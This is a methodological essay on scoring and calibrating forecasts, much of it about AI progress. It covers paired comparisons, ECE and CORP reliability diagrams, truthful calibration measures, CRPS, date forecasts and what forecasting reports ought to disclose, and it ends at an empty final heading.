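In the coin model, suppose each period has its own secret coin and many questions. A gambler beats the honest forecaster overall only by guessing the coin correctly in more than about three-quarters of the periods. The chance of this is 50% with one period, 19% with five and about 5% with ten. Even with ten periods, if 20 gamblers guess independently, there is about a two-thirds chance that at least one of them beats the honest forecaster.

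The main drawback is time, since ten yearly periods take ten years. Researchers can test AI systems faster by asking about past events, but only events that the system didn't learn about in training. The period those events can come from has been shrinking as developers train models on more recent data and replace them sooner. Errors in different periods may also share a cause. A forecaster who underestimates the effect of larger training runs could make forecasts that are too low for several years in a row, and those years would count as less than one test each.

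### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

Two forecasters who answer the same questions often do badly on the same ones. Subtracting one's score from the other's on each question removes this shared variation, so the average difference usually has a narrower interval than a comparison of two separate averages.

Metaculus used this method in its spring 2026 tournament to compare a team of bots with a team of professionals on 99 shared questions. The bots' average difference was −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy and negative numbers favour the professionals. The 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result doesn't establish which team was better. If the differences had an average correlation of only 0.02 between questions and the calculation ignored it, the correct interval would be about 1.7 times as wide, or roughly −7.5 to 5.

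Pairing doesn't remove correlation when one forecaster consistently expects more progress than the other. If the first says p and the second says r, the difference between their Brier scores is

p² − r² − 2(p − r)y.

When p is greater than r on every question, each event that happens moves the difference in the first forecaster's favour. If the events tend to happen together, these gains do too. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave all four AI outcomes higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, so a paired comparison of the two groups would still depend heavily on the pace of progress. A paired difference also hides errors that both forecasters made, such as the two groups' low forecasts for the benchmarks.

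## Which calibration measures suit forecasts about AI?

Most records of AI forecasts contain a few dozen questions, many of them correlated. Some calibration measures are useful with so few questions, while others mostly measure noise. The best choice also depends on whether the forecasts concern yes-or-no events, quantities or dates. The sample sizes below assume independent questions, so a record with correlated questions needs more of them.

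### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots how often events happened against the probability a forecaster gave them. If she is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. When her forecasts take many different values, the analyst usually divides the probability scale into bins and plots one point per bin.

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into a single number:

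ECE = sum over bins of (share of forecasts in the bin) × |average forecast − observed frequency|

Lower is better. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, used ten bins of equal width to test AI systems on 287 yes-or-no questions about events after 1 July 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had similar accuracy, with Brier Indices of 57.5 and 58.4, but their ECEs were 0.110 and 0.058. (GPT-6 Astra declined some political questions, so the two sets differ slightly.)

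Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would not get an ECE of zero, because the observed frequency in a bin of about 29 questions varies by chance. If her forecasts were spread evenly over the ten bins, her expected ECE would be about 0.06. GPT-6 Astra's ECE is therefore no worse than a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically get, while Opus 5.5's is too high for chance to be a good explanation. On a record of 38 questions, like the one from the 2022 tournament, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of around 0.15. Reducing her expected ECE to 0.02 would require about 2,600 questions.

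ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a forecaster gives 48% to ten events, of which seven happen, and 52% to ten others, of which three happen. Ten equal bins have a boundary at 50%, so the two groups are separated and her ECE is 0.22. With nine equal bins, both groups fall into the middle bin. Her average forecast there is 50% and half the events happened, so her ECE is zero.

The same thing happens with real forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins and got three very different diagrams. The one with ten bins had a sharp spike at about 25%, where there were few forecasts.

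### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, proposed a method, CORP, that removes this choice. It assumes only that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as events with lower ones. CORP sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and first treats each outcome as its own frequency, 0 or 1. Wherever the frequency falls as the forecast rises, it pools the neighbouring forecasts and replaces their frequencies with the average.

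Suppose six forecasts are 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and the outcomes are no, yes, no, no, yes and yes. The "yes" at 20% comes before a "no" at 40%, so the algorithm pools them at 50%. The outcome at 60% is also "no", which counts as 0% and is below 50%, so it joins the pool and the frequency drops to 33%. The frequencies are now 0%, 33%, 33%, 33%, 100% and 100%. They never fall as the forecasts rise, so the algorithm stops. In the earlier example with 48% and 52%, it would pool all 20 forecasts at 50%.

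For the European Centre's ensemble forecasts for Niamey, the algorithm estimated that it rained 12.5% of the time when the forecast probability was between 17% and 38%, and 48% of the time when it was between 40% and 81%. The ensemble overstated the chance of rain over much of the scale. Its miscalibration of 0.066 exceeded its discrimination of 0.044, so its Brier score of 0.266 was worse than the 0.244 for always forecasting the base rate.

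Chance still affects CORP's results. In the six-question example, CORP gives a miscalibration of 0.10, though six questions are far too few to show that the forecasts are miscalibrated. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add uncertainty bands. They assume that the forecasts were calibrated, simulate new outcomes from them many times, and shade the range that contains 90% of the resulting frequencies at each forecast level. A curve far outside the band is evidence of miscalibration. The simulations treat the questions as independent, so the bands would be too narrow for most records of forecasts about AI.

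### Do calibration measures reward honesty?

The papal election example from Paleka and colleagues shows a problem that better bins can't fix. The table compares a uniform forecast with one that favoured five front-runners, including the eventual winner.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 10% for five front-runners | 0.0098 | 0.0085 | 0.032 |

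The second forecast is better on both proper scores but has a worse ECE. It could not have looked perfectly calibrated, because at most one of the five front-runners can win, so the observed frequency among them had to be either 0% or 20% rather than 10%.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that all the established calibration measures they examined, including ECE, share this fault. On each of them, a forecaster never looks worse calibrated if she replaces every forecast with her own average forecast, whatever the outcomes. Errors in opposite directions then fall into the same bin and cancel.

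When questions are independent, a forecaster can't lower her expected averaged two-bin calibration error by reporting dishonestly. To compute this error, we split the forecasts into a low group and a high group at some boundary. In each group, we subtract the number of events that happened from the sum of the forecasts and square the result. We then add the two squares, divide by the square of the number of questions, and average over all possible boundaries. The expected error is the sum of two terms. The first is never negative and is zero when the forecaster is honest, and her reports can't change the second.

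Suppose a forecaster believes one event has a 20% chance of happening and another, independent event has an 80% chance. She can report these beliefs or say 50% for both.

| Report | Expected ECE | Expected two-bin error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

A forecaster can sometimes halve her expected ECE by hiding what she knows. The two-bin error removes that advantage, but only the Brier score rewards her for being informative. The two-bin error also doesn't guarantee that honesty gives the lowest expected error when outcomes depend on each other. If exactly one of 100 cardinals will become pope, giving each a 1% chance always produces a two-bin error of zero, while an honest forecast that favours some cardinals does not always do so. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) defines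 honesty for any joint distribution of outcomes, the stricter standard that correlated AI questions would require.

Forecasters who see results as they go have another way to cheat. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which each coin toss is followed by one event that can't happen and one that must. An honest forecaster gives heads 50%, the impossible event 0% and the certain event 100%. Her 50% forecasts usually come true slightly more or less than half the time. A dishonest forecaster cancels each error by saying 50% for the impossible event after heads, and for the certain event after tails. Exactly half of her 50% forecasts then come true, so she looks perfectly calibrated even though she deliberately made bad forecasts.

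Haghtalab and colleagues propose scoring a random subset of the questions, which makes it hard for a forecaster to know which past errors to cancel with later forecasts. Under their measure, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a constant multiple of the lowest possible expected penalty.

These incentives matter most when a calibration measure decides a prize or a ranking. A proper score is safer for that purpose, with a calibration measure used to find errors that the forecaster can correct. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example of such a correction. Fitting a smooth curve to convert Claude Sonnet 4's stated probabilities into corrected ones cut its ECE from 0.104 to 0.034 and its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. Its discrimination, the chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that didn't, stayed at 72.3%, compared with 95.8%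 for the human forecasts.

### The score a forecaster should expect

One way to check calibration without bins is to compare a forecaster's actual Brier score with the score her probabilities imply. If her forecast p is the event's true probability, her expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%. Metaculus Journal's *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* proposes averaging this expected score over all her questions to help readers interpret her actual score.

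The implied score helps show how hard the questions were. Metaculus, for example, has disputed the view that a Brier score of 0.207 on AI questions is no better than a coin toss. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always said 71% or 29% would expect about that score, so a score of 0.207 is consistent with good calibration and moderate discrimination.

For one question, the gap between the actual and implied scores is

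(p − y)² − p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)(p − y).

If a forecast gives an event probability p and the true probability is q, the expected gap is (2p − 1)(p − q). The gap is positive when the forecast is too extreme or on the wrong side of 50%, and negative when it is on the right side but too cautious. When the prediction markets gave security events a 75% chance, 63% of them happened, so the gap is 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06.

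The gap between the actual and implied scores is easy to game. Metaculus Journal points out that someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 on both, for a perfect gap of zero. In the journal's simulations, which used 1,000 forecasts at a time, making the forecasts more or less extreme mainly changed the implied score, while adding random errors mainly worsened the actual score.

For forecasts about AI, a worse fault of the gap is that it can miss a consistent bias. Suppose a forecaster underrates progress by 20 points on every question. She gives 30% to 20 milestones, of which 10 happen, and 70% to another 20, of which 18 happen. Her forecasts were too extreme in the first group and too cautious in the second, so the average gaps of 0.08 and −0.08 cancel.

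Her probabilities add up to 6 + 14 = 20 expected milestones, but 28 happened, which reveals the bias. If her probabilities were right, the count would have a standard deviation of about 2.9, so 28 is 2.8 standard deviations too high. Comparing these totals is the best first check on a small record of AI forecasts, since the main concern is usually whether the forecaster expects too much or too little progress. The check needs about 40 independent questions to reliably detect a bias of 20 points, and about 165 to detect one of 10 points. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so forecasts about capabilities and forecasts about effects need separate totals.

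### Benchmark scores and revenue

For quantities, the simplest measure is interval coverage, the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the outcome. If she gives 80% intervals for 20 independent questions, about 16 should contain it. If her intervals are well calibrated, the chance that 12 or fewer do is only 3%. Intervals from different people on the same question aren't independent. All the revenue intervals in the AI Digest survey were checked against the same outcome, so together they are closer to one observation than to many.

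A forecaster can game coverage by giving absurdly wide intervals on four questions out of five and an absurdly narrow one on the fifth. To prevent this, we can use quantile loss. For a forecast x of the level that the outcome has probability t of falling below, the loss is

t(y − x) if the outcome y is above x, and (1 − t)(x − y) if it is below.

Adding the losses at 10% and 90% and multiplying by ten gives a score for an 80% interval. This score equals the interval's width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. AI revenue in 2025 was $30.4 billion, so an interval of $8 billion to $35 billion would score 27. An interval of $12 billion to $22 billion is narrower but would score worse, at 10 + 10 × 8.4 = 94, because it misses the outcome by $8.4 billion.

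The probability integral transform (PIT) uses the whole forecast distribution. It is the probability that a forecast gave to values at or below the outcome, and Prieto calculated it to look for bias in the Metaculus tournament. A calibrated forecaster's PIT values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Her distributions are too narrow if the values cluster at both ends, and too wide if they cluster in the middle.

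In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' probabilities for the three benchmark scores gave PIT values of about 0.91, 0.93 and 0.80. The experts' were 0.79, 0.75 and 0.57. If the benchmarks were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have three values of at least 0.80 only 0.8% of the time, and three of at least 0.57 about 8% of the time. But the benchmarks moved together, so these percentages overstate the evidence that each group underestimated the scores. A histogram of PIT values is of little use with three questions. About 30 questions would be enough to detect an average PIT value of 0.65 instead of the 0.5 expected from a calibrated forecaster.

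Even spacing doesn't prove skill, because someone who always gives the historical distribution can achieve it. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends CORP diagrams to single-number forecasts of quantities, but the extended diagrams also test only calibration. The CRPS is a better overall score because it rewards both calibration and narrow distributions. If a forecast puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so it allows a fair comparison with a single-number baseline such as "no change".

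The CRPS has the same units as the quantity being forecast, so we still can't average scores in dollars with scores in percentage points. One solution, which suits quantities that grow by multiplication, is to score the logarithm of each quantity. A forecast that is too low by a factor of two then gets the same penalty for revenue as for the length of software tasks. For benchmark scores, which can't exceed 100%, it makes more sense to divide each CRPS by that of a baseline forecast fixed in advance.

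### When the Brier score and CRPS disagree

A yes-or-no question about a quantity tests only one threshold, which can reverse a ranking of forecasters. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compared up to 29 language models from seven companies. Its measure of general capability was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

Their main test used FreeCiv, an empire-building strategy game. The researchers had computer players compete, paused each game and wrote a description of it. The models then forecast later developments, such as the size of a treasury. Some questions asked for the probability of a yes-or-no event, and the researchers scored those forecasts with the Brier score. Matched questions asked for five points on a probability distribution, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the researchers scored those with the CRPS.

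They repeated the CRPS test on simulated epidemics, which grew exponentially and then declined after an intervention, and on series that grew linearly before a sudden fall. They also used records of 1,339 measles seasons in US states from 1928 to 1962. The table shows the rank correlation between capability and accuracy at long range, where a negative number means more capable models did worse.

| Data | Brier score | CRPS |
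|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | +0.45 | −0.42 |
| Measles | about 0 | −0.41 |
| Simulated epidemics | – | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a fall | – | +0.61 |

In the strategy game, the CRPS correlation was +0.67 at the shortest range, so the more capable models were better at following a trend while it lasted. At longer ranges, they raised their 90th percentiles to allow for continued growth but changed their 10th percentiles little. When growth stopped, those high forecasts greatly worsened their scores.

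Scoring forecasts at a single threshold can completely hide differences in how far off they were. Suppose weekly cases fall from 1,000 to 100. Two models had each given a 60% chance of more than 1,000 cases, so both have a Brier score of 0.36. But if one model's 90th percentile was 5,000 and the other's was 500,000, their quantile losses at that level are 490 and about 50,000.

The different questions don't explain the reversal. Merrill and colleagues calculated Brier scores from the same distributions for the types of game question on which declines were common. For those types, the correlation with capability was +0.50 using Brier scores and −0.50 using CRPS.

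The size of the effect is less certain. The 95% interval for the −0.42 runs from −0.72 to −0.02, and influenza data showed no reversal. Telling the models which country's COVID-19 cases they were forecasting changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, but similar information made no difference for hyperinflation. Newer models have since surpassed Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study. A few enormous forecasts can dominate an average CRPS in raw units, so scoring on a log scale might have produced a smaller reversal.

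The study didn't test forecasts about AI. But AI revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete have also grown exponentially, and nobody knows when that growth will slow. If forecasters are asked only whether revenue will pass $30 billion, their answers won't show who thought $60 billion was the upper limit and who thought $600 billion was plausible. Merrill and colleagues recommend the CRPS, the log score, or Brier scores at several high thresholds.

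### Forecasts of dates

Forecasts of when a capability will arrive are hard to score because it may not arrive for decades, but we can score part of each forecast now. Suppose that at the start of 2026, two people gave these probabilities that a capability would have arrived.

| By the end of | Forecaster who expects it early | Forecaster who expects it late |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% | 4% |
| 2027 | 40% | 8% |
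| 2028 | 55% | 13% |

The first forecaster gave a 60% probability that the event would not arrive by the end of 2027, and the second gave 92%. If it has not arrived by then, their log scores are 0.51 and 0.08, and the likelihood ratio is only 1.5 to 1 in favour of the second. The first gave a 20% probability that it would arrive during 2027, and the second gave 4%, so if it does, the ratio is 5 to 1 in favour of the first. Evidence therefore accumulates slowly until the event arrives, when a single year can add a lot.

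The CRPS works similarly if we count only dates that have already passed. At the end of each year without the event, we add the square of the probability that it would have happened by then. After two years the totals are 0.20 and 0.008. Forecasters still have an incentive to be honest as long as the analyst fixes the scoring date in advance. An analyst who waits until the capability arrives to score the forecasts is again selecting by outcome.

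Scoring only resolved questions causes a similar bias. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve "yes" in 2026, but it can't resolve "no" until the deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to each of ten milestones by 2030, and two arrive in 2026. If she is scored then, her record will show that both resolved events happened, which makes 30% look too low even if only three of the ten happen by 2030. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one set of past questions, and at least 10% in another, could be answered just from knowing that they had already resolved. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the evaluation date.

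The early LEAP results have a related problem. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low at any time but can't prove too high until the year ends. The LiveCodeBench Pro miss was real, but a list of misses compiled mid-year will contain mostly underestimates even if the panel has no bias.

#### What revisions can show

Forecasters often revise their median date, the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The median can move later just because time passes without the event, so a later median is not necessarily an admission of error. The first forecaster above has a median in late 2028. If nothing happens by the end of 2027, her original probabilities imply only a 15/60 = 25% chance for 2028, so her median moves beyond that year even if she learns nothing else. A small change in probability can also have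 a large effect on the median. Someone who thinks there is a 49% chance that the event will ever happen has no median date, but she would have one if she raised that chance to 51%.

Probabilities for a fixed date are easier to interpret. If a forecaster expects her probability of arrival by 2030 to be higher next month, she should raise it today, so her revisions should have no predictable direction. If her first forecast is p, the squares of her revisions should total p(1 − p) on average by the time the question resolves. For a first forecast of 10%, the expected total is 0.09. If she climbs from 10% to 100% in 18 steps of five points, the squares total only 0.045, which suggests she reacted too slowly. If she starts at 30% and moves between 30% and 50% ten times, they total 0.40, nearly twice the expected 0.21, which suggests she overreacted. A calibrated forecaster's total also varies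 from question to question, so a single question is weak evidence of either error.

Revisions can't show whose date is right. A panel's median can move earlier because its members changed their minds or because its membership changed, and the new date could be worse than the old one.

### Telling 1% from 3%

The difference between a 1% and a 3% chance of a catastrophe could justify very different spending on prevention, but it is extremely hard to test which forecast is more accurate. Each event that happens favours the 3% forecast by 3 to 1, while each one that doesn't favours the 1% forecast by only 0.99 to 0.97, so it takes about 54 non-events to offset the evidence from one event.

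Suppose we have 265 independent questions of this kind. We expect about 2.7 events if the probability is 1% and about 8 if it is 3%. If we reject the 1% forecast when six or more events happen, we will reject it about 5% of the time when 1% is right and fail to reject it about 19% of the time when 3% is right. To reduce both errors to about 5%, we would need around 520 questions. Telling 0.1% from 0.3% would take about ten times as many.

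A run without any events is also weak evidence that a very low forecast is accurate. A run of 38 questions with no events is only 2.2 times as likely if the true probability is 1% as it is if the true probability is 3%. At 3%, the run would have to reach 99 questions before its probability fell below 5%. The Brier score barely penalises the error, because forecasting 1% when the true probability is 3% worsens the expected score by just 0.0004 per question.

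Correlation between questions may make the test impossible. An average correlation of 0.01 limits the effective sample size to 100, however many questions we ask. No record of severe AI outcomes comes close to that size. Forecasters can be tested on smaller, more frequent incidents, but good calibration on those doesn't establish that a 1% forecast of catastrophe should have been 1% rather than 3%.

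### Matching the measure to the forecast

The table gives approximate minimum numbers of independent questions. Except for ECE, these numbers are enough to detect the stated error about 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false positive.

| Type of forecast | Measure | Minimum sample |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no events, overall bias | Number of events expected and number that happened | 40 for a bias of 20 points; 165 for 10 points |
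| Yes-or-no events, errors at each probability level | CORP diagram with uncertainty bands | 40 near each level for errors of 20 points |
| Yes-or-no events, single calibration figure | ECE with ten bins | 2,600 to reduce the chance component to 0.02 |
| Quantities, width of intervals | Coverage of 80% intervals | 35 to tell 80% coverage from 60% |
| Quantities, overall bias | Average PIT value | 30 to tell 0.65 from 0.5 |
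| Quantities, overall accuracy | CRPS, on logarithms or relative to a baseline | Depends on the size of the difference between forecasters |
| Dates | Log score up to a date fixed in advance, then PIT values | 30 milestones that have arrived or passed their deadlines, for the same bias as above |
| Probabilities of about 1% | Log score and number of events | 265 to tell 1% from 3% |

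## What should a forecasting report disclose?

Readers can check a forecaster's scores, or apply a measure that suits them better, only if she publishes enough of her record. The US National Hurricane Center, which forecasts storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, is a good model. It publishes average errors for each season and a separate report on every storm (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025, *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*).

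### Hurricane forecasts, by season and by storm

Every six hours during a storm, the Center forecasts its position and wind speed for up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares these forecasts with the "best track", its final reconstruction of what each storm did. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for 2025. A forecast counts only if the storm was a tropical cyclone both when the Center made the forecast and at the time the forecast was for. If a storm changes unexpectedly and the Center issues a special update, the Center still scores the original forecast, so it can't improve its record by replacing a bad one.

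The Center also compares its errors with those of a baseline forecast that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the history of past storms:

skill = 100% × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

Readers need both figures, because they can give very different impressions of the same year. In 2025 the Center's average error for Atlantic wind speeds two days ahead was 13.7 knots, well above its official target of 10. But the baseline's errors were also much larger than usual, because an unusually high share of the forecasts involved storms that strengthened rapidly, so the Center's skill stayed close to its record high. In slides for a government meeting, its parent agency, NOAA, called 2025 one of the Center's most skilful years for forecasting wind speed, which was fair even though the Center missed its target.

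The annual report also gives errors for each storm and shows that a few very bad forecasts pull the mean error in storm position above the median. It mentions large wind-speed errors for Humberto, which strengthened rapidly, and for Jerry, which did not strengthen as predicted. It also checks the calibration of 664 Atlantic forecasts of whether a patch of disturbed weather would become a tropical cyclone. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, but when the Center gave a 10–30% chance over seven days, cyclones formed more often than that.

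The storm reports explain individual errors. Hurricane Otis strengthened by 90 knots in 21 hours before it hit Acapulco, Mexico, in October 2023 and killed at least 52 people. *Hurricane Otis* (Reinhart and Reinhart, 2024) compares the Center's forecast errors for the storm with its usual errors and with those of the baseline.

| Average error two days ahead | Center, Otis | Center, 2018–22 | Baseline, Otis | Baseline, 2018–22 |
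|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position (nautical miles) | 135.5 | 56.0 | 86.9 | 156.9 |
| Wind speed (knots) | 51.7 | 12.8 | 30.0 | 18.6 |

The Center did worse than the baseline on both measures. The baseline's errors suggest that Otis's wind speed was unusually hard to forecast but its path should have been easier than most. These figures come from only six forecasts, and Cangialosi and colleagues warn that the baselines are less useful for judging a single storm than a season.

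Reinhart and Reinhart also separate the parts of the forecast that failed from those that worked. The Center gave a high chance of a storm forming more than five days before one did, and it issued the hurricane warning 21 hours before damaging winds reached Acapulco. But neither the forecasters nor their models predicted that the storm would strengthen so fast, and most of the models did worse than the Center. A seasonal average would hide nearly all of this. If a season had 200 two-day forecasts with the usual error of 12.8 knots, replacing six with forecasts as bad as those for Otis would raise the average only to 14.0 knots.

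The National Hurricane Center writes these critiques for harmless storms as well as disasters. It described its forecasts of the formation of an earlier storm called Otis, in 2017, as "rather poor", even though the storm caused no deaths or damage. Because the reports cover every storm, the collection avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

Different readers use different parts of this record. The National Hurricane Center created its verification web pages in 2005 because people often asked how accurate its forecasts were. Local news outlets report the annual averages, as ClickOrlando did in *The future of forecasting* (2026). Researchers can download the center's individual forecast errors for Atlantic storms since 1970 to do their own analysis.

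### What forecasting platforms publish

Metaculus publishes much of its record. Its API gives registered users the full history of the crowd's forecast on each question and the rules for deciding the answer, according to documentation on Mintlify. A third-party guide on skills.sh also lists spreadsheet downloads of question data. Since 2018, readers have been able to filter the site's average scores by date and subject and see how widely the scores vary (Metaculus, *Track record improvements*, 2018).

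Individual users' forecasts are less open. Researchers can ask Metaculus for its private data, according to niplav, who built a software library for comparing forecasts from several platforms. This protects users' privacy, but makes an individual's record harder for ordinary readers to check than the crowd's.

ForecastBench has released enough data for outsiders to compare its entries with market prices. A benchmark that adjusts its scores for difficulty, as ForecastBench does, should also publish its difficulty estimates and the code that produces them.

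Prediction markets produce a public history of prices as they operate. On Manifold, for example, anyone can compare a contract's price with its outcome. But the price history doesn't show which price to score, and the creator of a Manifold market normally decides its outcome. Readers therefore need to know how the creator applied the rules as well as what the price was.

### What each disclosure prevents

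A forecaster who writes her questions after the event can choose ones that suit her. Even honest researchers end up with biased questions when they write them from old news stories to test AI systems, because news reports mostly cover things that happened and suggest questions nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. In one collection of such questions, Paleka and colleagues found a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Even weak classifiers could exceed 80% accuracy on the collection's yes-or-no questions by exploiting these patterns. Publishing the questions and their rules before anyone makes a forecast prevents these problems.

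Each forecast also needs a date. For an AI system tested on past events, that date must be no earlier than the latest information the system could have seen. Filtering search results by date can still let later information through. Paleka and colleagues searched for the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize and restricted the results to the months before the October announcement, but one result dated January mentioned the prize. A developer's stated training cutoff isn't a reliable limit either, so Paleka and colleagues suggest using the model's release date. Forecasts about events after that date are much safer evidence, provided the system can't search for the answers.

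If a forecaster updates often, the report has to state which of her forecasts it scores, because readers can't interpret the score otherwise. The crowd forecasts on Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.126 when a researcher averaged over the whole life of each question, but about 0.092 when a reader used only the forecasts at resolution. In a comment on *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*, the reader asked why the figures differed. Both were correct, but a menu setting had selected different forecasts to score.

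A dishonest forecaster can also remove bad forecasts by voiding questions. If her average score on 100 questions is 0.20 and she finds an excuse to void ten on which she scored 0.81, her average improves to 0.13. A report should therefore list every voided question with its forecast and the reason it was voided, and show how the average would change under each possible outcome of those questions.

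Voided forecasts can also outnumber scored ones. World Monitor, a website that publishes AI forecasts about geopolitics and the economy, released a scorecard in July 2026. In *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, Habib (2026), the site's founder, reported that the site had voided 92 of 124 forecasts, mostly because the rules were too vague to settle them. The average score covered only the other 32. Habib deserves credit for publishing the number of voids, since readers who saw only the average would have thought the record was complete.

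The same scorecard shows why the choice of baseline matters. The average Brier score was 0.202, which Habib compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. But his calibration table implies that only five of the 32 events happened. Saying 0% every time would have scored better, at 0.156, and forecasting the base rate every time would have scored 0.132. The system's forecasts implied about 13 events, so on these figures its probabilities were far too high overall. World Monitor later withdrew the figures, so they can't establish how good the system was, but a reader could have noticed in July that the 50% baseline was weak.

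A forecaster should choose the baseline before the outcomes are known, because otherwise she can try several and report the one she beats most easily. The football analysis company uanalyse compared its World Cup forecasts with a baseline that gave each possible result a one-third chance. Its *World Cup 2026 predictions review* describes this as a weak benchmark. The company had not fixed a stronger one based on team ratings before the tournament, and acknowledged that adding one later would make the comparison retrospective.

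Comparisons are also fair only if both forecasters answered the same questions. Google DeepMind's hurricane model was unavailable early in the 2025 season, so the Hurricane Center left the first two Atlantic storms out of its comparison. If an AI system declines difficult questions, the comparison should leave those questions out too, and the report should list them.

The thresholds for misses and false alarms should also be set in advance. After the 2022 tournament, a critic could have chosen a 25% threshold to count the superforecasters' 20.1% forecast for QuALITY as a miss, and a supporter could have chosen 20% to avoid counting it. However, thresholds affect only which events are labeled misses or false alarms, so readers with the full table can apply their own.

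A report should also give an interval for any average score. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* examined 64 yes-or-no AI questions on which the crowd's Brier score was 0.207. In simulations that assumed the questions were independent and the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Researchers who test several versions of a method should also report how many they tried. *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, which proposes a way of testing AI forecasters, reports this number for its trial on 24 past events. Its method cut the Brier score from 0.282 to 0.214, but the interval for the improvement included zero.

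### When the recorded outcome is wrong

On 7 October 2026, World Monitor withdrew its July figures after an audit of the scoring. Some outcomes were recorded without a check of the data that decided them. The scorer had counted some forecasts more than once. For some, it had used a later probability instead of the one first published, although the original post had promised that nobody would edit forecasts after the fact.

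Habib handled the correction well in some respects. He left the old figures visible, put a dated warning above them, listed the three kinds of error and pointed readers to a public page that tracks the fixes. But the notice doesn't include corrected scores or the number of forecasts affected, so readers can't tell whether the July results were slightly wrong or meaningless. A table of every forecast with its outcome and source would have let outsiders look for duplicates and check the outcomes.

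Incorrectly recorded outcomes particularly distort log scores. Suppose three forecasters always favor the outcome that happens, one with a probability of 95%, another with 99% and the third with 99.9%. Someone then records 5% of the outcomes incorrectly.

| Probability given to what really happened | Log score, correct outcomes | Log score, 5% wrong | Brier score, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.051 | 0.199 | 0.0475 |
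| 99% | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.0491 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.346 | 0.0499 |

The most confident forecaster should rank first, but the errors put her last. The Brier scores put the three forecasters in the same wrong order, though the differences are tiny. A forecaster who expects such errors can also improve her score by reporting less confidence than she has, even though the scoring rule is proper.

For rare events, a few wrong labels can reverse the conclusion. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance and another gives each a 3% chance. If none of the events happens, the record favours the first forecaster by about 8 to 1. If someone wrongly records two as having happened, the record favours the second by about 1.2 to 1. For a report on severe AI incidents, a second person should therefore check every recorded event and a sample of the non-events.

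#### Who should decide?

The person who decides an outcome shouldn't gain from it. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions, and its *Question Writing* tells authors not to give that power to themselves or other users. The competition rules give Metaculus the final decision "at its sole discretion". This removes one conflict of interest, but it also means a competitor can't take a dispute to anyone outside the company.

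Manifold gives the creator of each market more discretion. Under its guidelines, moderators can correct an outcome that everyone agrees is wrong, but should leave a defensible decision alone even if they disagree with it. They can void an ambiguous market if its creator has profited from the decision and has done this before. These rules save effort on thousands of small markets, but they would be too loose for a record used to judge forecasters, since an outcome only has to be defensible to stand.

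Strict rules can settle a question on a technicality, against what most people would consider the obvious answer. A reader points out in a comment on *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Harmful* that this sometimes happens on Metaculus. The written rules should still decide the score, because otherwise an organiser could overrule any outcome that seemed unfair. But the report can add a note with the obvious answer and the score it would have produced. The dispute over whether OpenAI had raised its CBRN rating needed such a note.

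A useful dispute log would give the date of each objection, the evidence, who made the decision and whether they had a stake in it. If the decision changes, the old outcome should stay visible next to the new one. Paleka and colleagues give Enron as an example of records being overwritten. The energy company drastically revised its past earnings, and many financial databases no longer hold the original figures, so anyone testing a forecasting method on them would be using information that nobody had at the time.

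Some outcomes stay uncertain even after a careful review. The Hurricane Center took months to publish its final report on Hurricane Melissa (The Watchers, *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane*, 2026). Reinhart and Reinhart put the typical uncertainty in the Center's final wind estimates at about 10%. For Hurricane Otis at landfall, that is 14 knots, more than the usual error in the Center's two-day wind forecasts. A forecasting report should give similar error bars for AI benchmark scores and warn readers when a question's outcome depends on a difference smaller than the error bar.

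### Does publicity make forecasts worse?

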